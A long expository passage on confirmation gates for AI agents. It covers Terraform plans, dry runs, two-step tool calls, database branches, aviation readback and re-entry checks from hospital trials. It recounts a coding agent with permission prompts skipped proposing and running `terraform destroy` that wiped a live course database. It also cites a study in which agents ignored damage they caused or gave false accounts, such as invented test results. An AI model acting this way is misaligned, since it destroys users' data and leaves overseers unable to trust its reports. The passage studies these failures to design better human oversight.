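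The state therefore binds each entry in the configuration to a real resource. For example, only the state determines which Amazon database the entry `aws_db_instance.customers` refers to.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform takes three steps to make a plan.

1. It looks up every object in the state at the cloud provider and corrects the state where the two differ. Engineers call this the refresh.
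2. It compares the configuration with the corrected state.
3. It proposes the actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

A separate command, `terraform apply`, carries out the actions. Unless someone gives it a plan made earlier, it computes a new one, displays it and waits for a "yes". Each action has a mark: `+` for create, `-` for destroy, `~` for change in place, and `-/+` for destroy and then create a replacement. Terraform replaces an object when the provider doesn't allow the change in place. Replacing a web server is often harmless, but a replacement database starts out empty.

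### Where a wrong target appears in a plan

Suppose a user tells an agent to "turn on encryption for the test database", and the agent edits the entry for the live one. Amazon's database service encrypts a database only when it creates it, so Terraform would produce something like this (shortened here):

```
  # module.live.aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
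      ~ arn = "arn:aws:rds:eu-west-1:111122223333:db:customers"
              -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (60 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The top line contains the resource address, the path to an entry in the configuration. The error is easiest to spot in the word `live`, but engineers chose that word, so it works like a display name. If someone ran the test configuration with the live account's credentials, the address would still read `module.test`.

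The `arn` line holds Amazon's identifier for the resource. It contains the region (`eu-west-1`) and the account number (`111122223333`), so a reader could spot the wrong account even when the address looks right. Like the volume ID in the PocketOS case, the account number needs a readable label beside it, such as "live account". `(known after apply)` marks a value that doesn't exist yet.

The next line gives the reason for the replacement. The user asked for encryption but would lose the data, and the loss would be just as bad if the agent had picked the right database. The last line is the easiest to check, because turning on a setting should normally destroy nothing.

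A plan to create something gives the approver less information. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the new server's identifier is unknown until the plan is applied. The region appears among the input variables in a machine-readable version of the plan, but few approvers will open that. An agent could therefore plan ten servers in the wrong account without anything in the list looking odd. The gate should look up which account the credentials belong to with the provider and print it at the top.

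A long plan needs ranking, just as a long list of records does. The plan's machine-readable version lists the actions for each object and the reason for any replacement, so code can show every destruction and replacement first.

### When the state has moved on

Terraform's `-out` option saves the plan to a file. Applying that file performs only the actions in it, even on another machine the next day. This provides much of the same protection as a gate that ties an approval to a call's exact arguments. However, the file stores passwords and other secrets in plain text, so anyone who keeps old plans as a record of approvals has to protect them.

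The state may change between the plan and the apply. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains how Terraform detects this. Each version of the state has a serial number, which goes up whenever Terraform saves new content, and a "lineage", which identifies the series of versions it belongs to. A saved plan records both, and Terraform won't apply the plan unless both match the latest state. HashiCorp's hosted service discards stale plans automatically and may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

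The serial number is a version check, so it has the drawback that Zheng and colleagues measured. Any change to the same state makes the plan stale, even a harmless change to an unrelated server. If a team keeps everything in one state, approvers may have to review nearly identical plans repeatedly.

The check also misses changes that bypass Terraform. If a colleague resizes the database by hand in Amazon's web console after the plan is made, the state and its serial number stay the same, and Terraform still accepts the plan. Newer versions also show the approver fewer of the outside changes made before the plan. According to a support page from IBM, which owns HashiCorp, the plan now mentions them only if they relate to something Terraform proposes to modify.

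Some mismatches with the plan appear only during the apply. In a user report on GitHub, *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, the apply failed because a file's contents had changed after planning. Stopping is better than making a change nobody approved, but Terraform does not undo the changes it has already made, so the system can end up partly changed.

### Who gives the approval

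Terraform does not distinguish between a person and an agent running it. It applies a saved plan without a confirmation prompt because it treats passing the file as approval (HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*). An agent can therefore follow the recommended procedure, running `terraform plan -out=tfplan` and then `terraform apply tfplan`, without any person seeing the plan. The `-auto-approve` option also skips the prompt. The `-input=false` option disables all prompts, but Terraform then assumes the answer is no, so the apply fails.

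Another option, `-refresh=false`, makes Terraform plan without checking the real system, and HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. Such a plan could mislead even an approver who reads every line, so the gate should compute the plan itself, with fixed options. The gate should also hold the only credentials that can apply a plan. The agent can have read-only credentials for its own drafts.

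### A plan that nobody read

In February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, told the story in a post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

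Grigorev had asked the agent to add a new website to the infrastructure that ran the course platform. He was on a new laptop, and the state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create it all again. Grigorev expected the plan to list five or six objects and noticed that it listed about a hundred. But the agent was running in the mode that skips permission prompts and had already started to apply the plan. By the time he stopped it, it had created some duplicates.

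Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and to show him the list first. He then fetched the Terraform folder from the old laptop for comparison. When the agent unpacked it into the working folder, the old state file, which described the live platform, replaced the new one. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state, arguing that this would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought that was logical and let it run, and the command removed the database, the network and the load balancers. Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see, and it took 24 hours to get the database back.

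Terraform also computes a plan when it destroys resources. Grigorev doesn't mention anyone reading the plan in either of his accounts, and according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

It is less clear that reading the plan would have saved the database. He expected a long list of deletions, so the count might not have alarmed him. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so the resource addresses would have been the same too. He would have had to notice an identifier, or some other value that only the real database could have. A gate that added "created in 2023, 1.9 million answers from students" would have given him a much better chance. (The date is invented, but one table did hold 1,943,200 rows.)

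The destruction also deleted the automatic backups, which Grigorev hadn't expected. Terraform lists the objects it manages, and Amazon had made those backups itself, so the plan would have shown them at most as a setting in the database's long entry. Any dry run can predict only the effects its developers built into it.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads each plan and applies it himself.

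### Plans that the agent writes in prose

Many agents also present a plan in their own words before they start, such as "I will delete the duplicate resources and then create the website". Approvers seem to consider these plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than single commands. A prose plan helps settle what the user wants, but it is a weak check on targets because the agent writes it before it has identified the exact targets, and nothing forces the agent's later calls to match the plan.

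The agent's case for `terraform destroy` was a short written plan. It was right about the duplicates but wrong about the state file that the command would read. Unlike an agent's written promise, a computed plan is a prediction by the program that will make the changes, based on the records it will use. A saved plan also limits what that program may do.

Agents are also unreliable at reporting what they have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined reports of agents damaging files. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. The shares in ordinary use are surely lower, since these are cases that people found bad enough to report, but they are still a good reason to take the list of changes from the tool rather than from the agent.

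The two kinds of plan work well in sequence. The user can first agree to a prose plan to "delete the customers who have left", then check the 200 names that the database returns.

### What other dry runs simulate

Other tools offer something similar, but the word "dry run" covers very different amounts of simulation.

| Dry run | What it works out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | Differences between the configuration and the objects on record | Values that don't exist yet, and objects Terraform doesn't manage |
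| Kubernetes, server-side | The whole handling of a request, up to saving the result | Generated names and IDs, and everything that happens after saving |
| PowerShell `-WhatIf` | The targets that a command would reach | What would happen to them |
| Ansible check mode | Changes by the modules that support it | Tasks whose modules don't support it |

Kubernetes is a system that runs software across a group of servers. In a server-side dry run, the real system checks permissions, fills in default values and validates the result exactly as usual, but does not save it. If one of the checks would itself have a side effect, Kubernetes rejects the request (Kubernetes documentation, version 1.34). The command `kubectl diff` uses the dry run to show what would change. Kubernetes also has a client-side dry run. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document, describes it as only printing the object that the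 user would have sent.

Much of what Kubernetes does happens after it saves a request, when background programs called controllers act on it. In a dry run, controllers do nothing, no software starts, and Kubernetes contacts no outside system, according to the documentation of its add-on Knative. For example, a dry run of deleting a namespace, which is a named group of objects, reports one deletion, but in the real run a controller then deletes everything in the group.

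A Kubernetes dry run also needs the same permission as the real request, so an agent that can dry-run a deletion can carry it out. Here too, the gate should do the dry run instead of the agent.

In PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, adding `-WhatIf` to a command that supports it prints one line for each target instead of acting. In *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess*, Marquette uses it with a command to delete `*`, meaning every file in a folder, and gets a list of three files, including `importantfile.txt`. This is very good at exposing a set of targets that is too wide, but it doesn't simulate the deletion. When the script reaches the point where it would delete a file, it prints a sentence its programmer wrote and moves on.

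`-WhatIf` can also fail to prevent changes. If a script module (a package of PowerShell functions) calls a function in another script module, the setting may not carry over, and the called function then runs as if `-WhatIf` had not been set.

Ansible sets up servers by running a list of tasks, each of which uses a module, such as one that copies a file. In check mode, modules that support it report what they would have changed, and the others "report nothing and do nothing", in the words of Ansible's *Validating tasks*. A missing report can therefore mean that a task would change nothing or that Ansible skipped it. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* says that Ansible skips the two common modules that run arbitrary commands, the ones that most need a preview. It also warns that any task marked `check_mode: no` makes its changes even in check mode.

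An agent's confirmation gate should have a record of what the dry run skips for each tool it covers, and a prompt built on a dry run should list the skipped steps. For example, "3 changes, 2 steps not simulated" is more accurate than "3 changes", though less reassuring.

### Two-step calls for tools without a dry run

Most of the tools an agent uses, such as a mail system or a customer database, don't have a dry run. Some actions allow only a limited one. For example, a program can work out who would receive an email and what it would contain, but it can't test the effects of the email without sending it.

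A designer can still split such a tool in two. One call prepares the action and returns a description, and the other carries it out:

```
propose_delete_customers(no_login_since = "2026-09-06")
   -> request 417: 200 customers, 3,140 invoices, expires 18:00
commit(request = 417)
```

The approver decides on request 417 between the two calls. The commit call accepts only the number, so the agent cannot change the target. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) suggests when to require this. It labels each tool by its effect, and the strictest label covers tools that delete data, contact people or move money. The agent must propose any such action and wait for the user to confirm it. Labelling takes a few lines per tool.

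The gate has to store the version number that the proposal relied on. Zheng and colleagues also tested their version check using a number that the agent had copied into its proposal. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes copied the wrong number and it happened to match the record's new version. Phi-4-mini, a small model, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals and had an unsafe write rate of 14.7%. When the software stored the number itself, no unsafe writes got through in the same tests. Larger models probably copy more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that.

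*Gecko* (2026) instead gives an agent simulated tools that return simulated responses, so that the agent can correct its calls before it makes real ones. This could catch a malformed address or a missing field. It is much less useful to an approver, because a simulated address book may not contain the second Alex Rivera.

### Copies of the data as a preview

An agent can also execute the action on a copy of the data. Copying a whole database takes time and space, so several systems now offer branches, which behave like separate copies but share data with the original until one of them changes (copy-on-write). *BranchBench* (2026) compares how different products implement branches. Neon marks a point in the database's log and shares every unchanged page from there, while Dolt stores data in a form that makes branches efficient to compare and merge.

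To preview the deletion of the inactive customers, the gate would make a branch of the live database, run the deletion there, and show the approver how the branch differs from the original. The differences would include the 3,140 invoices, without anyone having to search for linked tables, and most changes made by triggers. Using a branch also avoids locking live records while the approver reads. After approval, the gate would delete the stored list of IDs from the live data. The branch should have no network access, because a trigger that notifies customers could otherwise send real messages during the dry run.

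Agents already use branches heavily for their own experiments. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often. In tests reported in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), databases built for fast queries took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch than the quickest systems. That delay would add up for an agent that tries hundreds of alternatives, but an approver needs only one branch per decision.

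File changes can also be reviewed before they are applied. YoloFS, the file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them, and shows the agent what each command did. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job. The user could still reject those changes, although the test doesn't show whether a user would spot them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less.

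*Aegis OS* (2026) copies a software project in 0.7 to 6.3 milliseconds and lets the agent do anything inside the copy without a prompt. It asks for approval once, before merging the agent's work into the real project. This should reduce habituation, since the approver sees one prompt instead of dozens. But that prompt has to cover everything the agent did, and a wrong file among 60 changed ones is easy to miss. *Aegis OS* also lets a user grant a time-limited "lease" that allows merges without approval.

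Some changes can't be rehearsed in these copies. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that an AI model operates, notes that changes to certain special files that control the running system have no effect inside a copy. Other programs also can't see the agent's changes until the user commits them, and in this simple form the user can't undo them afterwards. Copying can be slow for work with large files. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that coding agents usually duplicate every file, changed or not, and proposes copying a file only when the agent first writes to it.

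An email leaves the copy as soon as the agent sends it. *Cordon* (2026) therefore treats a whole task as one transaction, which includes both the changes to local files and the pending outside effects. If the agent edits the draft contract and then emails it, the edit stays in the copy and the email waits in a queue. The approver can then see the finished attachment and the address `alex.rivera@northgate.example` together, before the edit or the email takes effect.

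## Readback in aviation radio and what carries over to agents

Showing a person the address before an agent sends an email helps only if the person notices when the address is wrong. Air traffic control has relied on a similar check for decades, and researchers have recorded how often it fails. When a controller gives an instruction by radio, the pilot repeats it (the readback), and the controller listens and corrects any mistake (the hearback).

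### The loop and its rules

Many aircraft share one radio frequency, so an instruction starts with a call sign, which identifies one flight. The controller might say, "American 10, turn left heading two one zero." The pilot answers, "Left heading two one zero, American 10." The call sign in the answer shows which crew is about to act. If the pilot says "three one zero" instead, the controller repeats the instruction and the pilot reads it back again. If the readback is right, the controller usually says nothing more.

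The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, lists the items that pilots must always read back. They are:

- route clearances
- any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, cross, taxi along or stop short of a runway
- the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, altitudes, headings and speeds.

ICAO also requires controllers to listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once. US guidance asks pilots to read back less, mainly altitudes, headings and runway assignments, but US controllers must obtain a readback of every instruction to stop short of a runway.

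"Roger" is not enough for these items because it tells the controller only that the pilot received the message, not what the pilot heard. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) describes a crew that asked to fly directly to a radio beacon. The controller answered "unable", and one of the pilots heard "when able". The other pilot replied with only the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the misunderstanding.

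Even the right number can mislead if the pilot leaves out what it refers to. In another of their cases, a controller told an aircraft to turn to heading 270, and the pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller thought the pilot was changing heading, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and the aircraft came closer to another than the rules allow.

### One error caught and one missed

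*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald et al., 2017) reproduces an exchange from Kennedy airport in New York. The controller told a crew to cross runway "three one left", and the pilot read back "one three left", a different runway. The controller repeated the instruction, and the pilot made the same mistake. On the third attempt, the controller said only the part the pilot had gotten wrong, twice, and the pilot read it back correctly.

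In one report that Cardosi and colleagues studied, a controller described a missed readback error. During a training session in heavy traffic, a controller told a crew to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn when leaving 3,000. The pilot's hurried readback gave 13 for the first altitude and 2 for the second. The controllers caught the 2 but missed the 13. Finding one error in a readback may make the listener less likely to look for another.

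The loop can also fail when the pilot repeats everything correctly. One controller meant to assign a heading of 50 degrees but said 200. The pilot read back 200, and the controller didn't notice. Cardosi and colleagues call this a "hearback type II" error, and it accounts for 18% of the 407 errors they counted. The readback lets the controller catch their own slip, but only if they compare it with what they intended rather than what they remember saying.

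### How often readbacks are wrong

Most measurements of readback come from recordings of ordinary radio traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers flights between airports, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers arrivals and departures. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) uses newer recordings of arrivals and departures from the five busiest US TRACONs.

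| Tapes | Hours | Readbacks with an error | Errors that controllers left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, 1993 report | 47 | under 1% | 11% (3 of 27) |
| Near airports, 1996 report | 48 | about 1% | 40% |
| Near airports, 2006 report | 52 | 6% | 92% |

Across the studies of the 1990s, which also covered control towers and taxiing aircraft, there was close to one readback error per hour on each frequency. Controllers corrected about two-thirds of them on average, ranging from 50% for taxiing aircraft to 89% for aircraft flying between airports.

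The jump to 6% and 92% doesn't show that pilots and controllers got much worse. Prinzo and colleagues point out that they scored each readback against the official wording, while the 1996 report doesn't describe its criteria. For example, if a controller told a pilot to keep a certain speed as far as a named point, repeating only the speed counted as an error. Omissions like this made up 64% of the errors they counted. With looser scoring, the error rate was 1.3%. They also sampled only the busiest periods, whereas half of the 1996 tapes came from moderate traffic.

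A similar explanation accounts for at least part of the 92%. Controllers corrected only 8 of the 461 omissions, and many of those probably didn't matter. According to Prinzo and colleagues, people who sit beside controllers commonly hear them whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback. Controllers can also see each aircraft on a screen and step in later if it goes the wrong way.

Still, in 128 of the errors, the pilot read back a wrong number, and controllers corrected only 38 of these (30%). Some of the rest may also have been harmless, but a wrong number is a much clearer error than a missing word. Controllers probably catch well over 8% but well under 100% of the errors that matter. These studies can't give a more precise rate because they didn't record which errors controllers noticed and chose to ignore.

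The measured rate of readback errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009), a later study of traffic between airports, found a wrong or transposed item in 4% of readbacks. Counting every omitted word as an error too would have raised the rate to 71%.

### Longer messages cause more errors

In the 2006 data, the error rate rose with the number of topics in the controller's message, such as a heading, a speed or an altitude. It was 3.8% for one topic, 6.1% for two, 8.5% for three and 25.7% for four. The effect appeared only during arrivals, when pilots are busiest, so long messages may cause errors mainly when people have other work to do. The study also didn't assign message lengths at random, so controllers may have sent their longest messages at the most difficult moments.

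Cardosi's earlier tapes show the same pattern. Clearances with five or more pieces of information were 4% of the total but produced 26% of the readback errors. Speaking speed also matters. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, 5% of complex clearances led to an error or a request to repeat when a controller read them at 156 words per minute, and 12% did when the same controller read them at 210.

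Controllers can reduce the load by splitting a message, and the 2009 report recommends at most three topics at a time. An agent that reads its intended action aloud should probably follow the same rule. If a user asks it to email a contract, move a meeting and cancel a booking, three short readbacks would be easier to check than one long one. This is an extrapolation, because the aviation studies measured people who had to repeat a message, whereas an approver only has to judge it.

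### People hear what they expect

Recordings can't show why someone missed an error, so Cardosi and colleagues studied 386 reports that pilots and controllers had voluntarily sent to a US safety database between 1991 and 1996. These reports are one-sided accounts from memory, and people mostly report errors that had consequences, so percentages based on them don't apply to ordinary flights.

Pilots' expectations contributed to the error in 13% of the reports. Typically, a pilot heard the clearance they expected instead of the one the controller gave. In one case the crew expected runway 18 right, partly because the left runway had been under construction on recent flights. The controller apparently cleared them for 18 left, but the crew, all wearing headsets, heard 18 right, and the captain read that back.

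Cardosi and colleagues argue that controllers miss errors during hearback because over 99% of readbacks are correct, so they expect to hear a correct one. This is an interpretation, since most reports of missed readback errors gave no cause, but it fits the evidence that people overlook rare errors on screens. Similarly, an approver who has asked for an email to the lawyer expects to see the lawyer's name, so "Alex Rivera" will look right.

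Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers check the readback against the flight strip, a written record of the clearances they have given each flight, instead of relying on memory. They don't think it useful to tell controllers to concentrate harder.

Pilots also answered calls meant for someone else. Similar call signs were the most common single factor, cited in 56 of the 386 reports, and the controller had warned the crews about the similarity in only one of those cases. Cardosi and colleagues recommend giving that warning every time. The equivalent in an agent's confirmation prompt would be "You have another Alex Rivera, at Harlan Legal."

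### Reading back laboratory results

Hospitals use readback when a laboratory telephones an urgent result to a ward. The person who takes the call writes the result down and reads it back, and the caller checks it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, began requiring this in 2003.

Joan Barenfanger and colleagues reported in 2004 on 822 such calls. Readback revealed 29 errors (3.5%), including wrong patient names and wrong results, and the callers corrected them. Readback took only seconds per call, which is worthwhile because a result attached to the wrong patient can lead to the wrong treatment.

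The 29 errors include only those that somebody noticed, so the study can't show what share of errors readback catches. It also didn't compare wards that used readback with wards that didn't. The callers had an advantage over most approvers, because they had the correct name and result in front of them while they listened.

### Software that listens for errors

If people are poor at hearback, a program could do some of it. Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, tested this on recordings from Kennedy airport. Their program transcribed both sides of the conversation, extracted the instruction from each, and compared the two.

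In a simulation, a program checked pilots' readbacks of one instruction, an order to stop short of a runway. It raised an alert whenever the readback lacked either the words "hold short" or the runway. Of 220 instructions, 21 had an incomplete or missing readback, and the program flagged 19 of these (90%). It also raised 18 false alerts on the 199 good readbacks (9%), mostly because pilots' speech was hard to transcribe. The program got about a third of pilots' words wrong, compared with 15% of controllers' words.

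Errors are rarer in ordinary traffic, so most alerts there would be false. If one readback in 100 were faulty and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 11 would be correct.

Chen and colleagues think that even with perfect transcription, their rule would produce too many alerts, because it flags about one readback in 10. Controllers had already corrected many of the flagged readbacks. They also accept many readbacks that differ from the instruction, such as one that omits "turn right" when only one direction makes sense. The program would need to know which differences matter and wait to see whether the controller corrects the pilot. A later European project aimed to detect more than half of readback errors with a false alarm rate below 10%.

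An agent's gate needs no speech recognition, because it already has the user's typed instruction and the exact call as text. But it still has to determine which differences between the two matter. If the user wrote "my lawyer" and the address book lists Northgate as a software company, the gate could flag the conflict. If the user wrote only "Alex Rivera", both records match the instruction and there is nothing to flag.

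### What an agent should read back

An agent's user is like the controller, and the agent is like the pilot. The user gives an instruction, the confirmation prompt repeats it in some form, and the approver does the hearback. The readback makes a misunderstanding visible or audible, but someone still has to notice it, and in aviation the hearback is the weaker half of the loop.

The comparison with aviation breaks down when an agent has to look up its target. "Heading two one zero" already says exactly where to go, so a pilot who repeats it correctly has the right heading. "Alex Rivera" doesn't specify an email address, so the agent has to search for one. If the agent then says "Emailing Alex Rivera", it confirms that it heard the name, much as "roger" confirms that a pilot received a message, but it doesn't show the approver which address it selected.

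The readback therefore has to state what the search returned:

```
You asked for:  "Email the draft contract to Alex Rivera"
Will send to:   Alex Rivera, Northgate
                alex.rivera@northgate.example
```

The first line can still reveal that a voice assistant misheard the name, or that the user typed "Alex" but meant "Alice", which is the hearback type II error again. It also gives the approver something to compare, as the flight strip does for a controller. The comparison is weaker here because the user's words don't mention Harlan Legal, so the approver has to supply that from memory.

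The readback should also name the kind of thing a number refers to. "Cancel 417" could mean an order, a customer or a booking, much as "270" could mean a heading or an altitude. "Cancel order 417, two office chairs for Osei Logistics" is much less ambiguous.

Spoken readbacks need extra care with identifiers. In the 2009 study, two-thirds of pilots' requests for a repeat were about messages containing the name of a place or a control facility. Prinzo and colleagues recommend that controllers say such names again and spell them out if necessary. A voice assistant could do the same with an unfamiliar domain, for example by saying "harlan hyphen legal, with a hyphen". Reading out a whole email address at ordinary speed would probably not help much.

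Cardosi and colleagues warn pilots never to read back a doubtful clearance in the hope that the controller will correct it, but to ask instead. An agent that has found two Alex Riveras should likewise ask which one is meant. It shouldn't choose one and rely on the approver to object, because the approver may well say "yes" to a name that sounds right.

### Asking explicitly or mentioning the target in passing

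Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that give train times, distinguish two ways for a system to confirm what it has understood. An explicit confirmation is a question that the user has to answer, such as "Shall I send it to the Alex Rivera at Harlan Legal?" An implicit confirmation mentions the target while moving on to something else, as in "I'm sending it to Alex Rivera at Harlan Legal. What should the subject line be?" With an implicit confirmation, the user has to interrupt if the target is wrong.

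In 1995, the speech researchers Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two train timetable programs that differed in this way. The one with explicit confirmation completed more requests successfully and produced fewer exchanges that needed repair, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to decide whether reliability or brevity mattered more, and for train times the choice is close. For an email that nobody can unsend, the longer conversation seems worthwhile.

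Implicit confirmation makes correction harder because the user has to do two things at once. If a caller asks for trains to Rotterdam and the system replies, "On what day do you want to travel to Amsterdam?", the caller has to reject the city and deal with the question about the day. Emiel Krahmer and colleagues found in 2001 that callers to Dutch timetable services tended to give longer answers, with more repetition and correction, when the system had misunderstood them. Such answers are also harder for the system to interpret.

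A user who doesn't notice that an agent has the wrong target will answer its next question. If the agent asks "What should the subject line be?" and the user replies "Draft for your review", the agent will take the reply as consent to the address. Radio hearback has the same weakness, because a controller's silence normally counts as agreement whether they checked the readback or missed it.

An explicit question at least requires an answer, but a habitual "yes" means little more than silence. Implicit confirmation may therefore be better for small, easily reversed actions, such as adding a private calendar entry, because it reserves explicit questions for actions that need them.

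Many dialogue systems use the speech recogniser's confidence to choose between explicit and implicit confirmation. They ask explicitly when confidence is low, confirm in passing when it is fairly high, and skip confirmation when it is very high. This is sensible for misheard words but a poor guide to wrong bindings. If a contact search returns only the former colleague, the agent will be highly confident and skip the question when the user needs it most. Possible damage is a better basis for the choice. An email that carries a contract outside the company should get an explicit question, however sure the agent is of the address.

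## Making the approver type or choose the target again

An approver can answer "yes" to any prompt without thinking about it. Re-entry requires the approver to type the target or pick it from a list instead. Software then compares their answer with the target in the pending call, and the call runs only if the two match.

### Stating the target instead of recognising it

A prompt that displays `alex.rivera@northgate.example` relies on the approver to notice if the address is wrong. With re-entry, the gate hides the address and shows the question "Which company does this Alex Rivera work for?" An approver who is thinking of the lawyer types "Harlan Legal". The address book lists Northgate for the address in the call, so the gate stops the email even if the approver hasn't noticed an error.

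Hospital staff can do the same without a computer. Relias Media's *Dangerous Patient Identification Errors and How to Avoid Them* lists asking a patient "Are you Mr. X?" instead of "Tell me your name" as a risky habit. A drowsy patient might well agree to the wrong name but is very unlikely to say it unprompted.

Re-entry doesn't depend on the approver reading an address and recognising that it is wrong. It has two requirements of its own:

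catch rate = P(own answer) × P(answer separates)

P(own answer) is the chance that the approver answers from what they intended instead of copying something on the screen. P(answer separates) is the chance that the correct answer differs between the intended target and the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of approvers answer from their own intention. If the gate requires the recipient's surname, the catch rate for the two Riveras is zero, because "Rivera" fits both, but if it requires the company, the rate is 70%. The gate automatically blocks the call when the answer doesn't match the call's target, so the approver doesn't have to decide to click "no".

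Unlike in radio readback, where the receiver repeats the instruction, here the sender must repeat part of it. This takes some effort, and senders will sometimes mistype a correct answer, causing a false refusal.

### Names, lists and separate devices

In the most familiar version, the owner of a GitHub repository, which holds a project's code and history, must type the repository's full name before GitHub deletes it. Amazon's web console does the same for storage buckets. Both pages show the name, so the user can copy it, which makes this a weak form of re-entry. It still forces people to read the name, and someone who believes they are in the test project may stop when they find themselves typing `live`.

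A list suits an agent better when several candidates exist:

```
Email draft-contract.docx to which Alex Rivera?
  ( ) Harlan Legal     last email: yesterday
  ( ) Northgate        last email: 14 months ago
  ( ) neither of these
```

The list must not mark the agent's choice, or the prompt turns back into a yes/no question. The gate should also build the list from its own search and vary the order. If k names appear in random order, an approver who always clicks the first one without reading will stop 1 − 1/k of the wrong actions and the same share of the right ones. With two names, that is half of each, which is useless as a check. But an approver who contradicts the agent on half of the correct emails is plainly not reading, and a long row of "yes" clicks would not reveal this.

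Retyping every target is impractical when an action affects 200 customers. The confirmation prompt can instead have the approver enter the number of records they expect and check it against the actual count.

Banks have a more secure version, designed for customers whose computers may be infected. Under "what you see is what you sign", the customer enters a payment on the computer and then checks it on a small trusted device. In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) object that the customer must process the same details twice, and that people are unreliable at comparing numbers, as AlZomai and colleagues' bank experiment showed.

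Their alternative is "what you enter is what you sign". The customer first types the payee and amount into the trusted device. The device combines them with a value computed from the payment and a secret key, and shows the result as one code. The customer types the code into the computer, which passes it to the bank. If malicious software or a typing mistake alters the code, the payment and the value no longer match and the bank refuses the payment. The customer doesn't have to compare anything. Kiljan and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal in which the customer enters the payment on both the computer and the device, and the bank accepts it only if the two entries correspond. This is closer to re-entry in the sense used here, with software making the comparison.

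An agent could fill in every part of a payment except the payee, which the user would enter on a phone that the agent can't control. This would prevent a payment to the wrong account if the agent had confused two payees with the same surname. It wouldn't help if the user copied the account number from a forged invoice, because the bank would accept the wrong number that the user entered.

### The randomised trial in hospitals

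The best evidence on re-entry comes from hospitals, where it guards against orders for the wrong patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) studied 4,028 clinicians over 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the team randomly assigned clinicians to three groups. The first ordered as usual. The second saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to continue. The third had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen.

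The single click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2 to 28%), and re-entry cut them by 41% (29 to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so the advantage of re-entry is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Adelman and colleagues counted errors the way Salmasian and colleagues later did, by looking for orders that a clinician cancelled and soon placed for another patient. To test this method, they checked 223 such sequences and found that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They then estimated that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders on the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders.

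At that starting rate, the trial's results would look like this:

- no check: 58 per 100,000 orders
- one click: 58 × 0.84 ≈ 49
- re-entry: 58 × 0.59 ≈ 34

These figures are illustrations because the 58 comes from an earlier year, not from the trial's control group. The published odds ratio for re-entry, rounded to 0.60, would give 35. In a hospital system with a million orders a year, re-entry would prevent about 240 errors and leave about 340, which is a lot for a step that blocks all work until the clinician has identified the patient.

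As in the photograph studies, this count leaves out errors that nobody caught. If re-entry mainly stops mistakes that clinicians would have noticed a few minutes later anyway, it prevents less harm than 41% suggests. It could prevent more if it stops errors that nobody would have noticed. We can't tell from the trial which is true.

Re-entry also checks only what the person re-enters. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that in one large health system in 2018, clinicians cancelled and re-placed 11,537 orders because the patient was wrong, but 112,114 because some other detail was wrong, such as a drug's dose or frequency. Typing the patient's initials doesn't catch those other errors. Likewise, an approver who correctly picks Harlan Legal may still send the lawyer last month's draft.

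### Emergency departments

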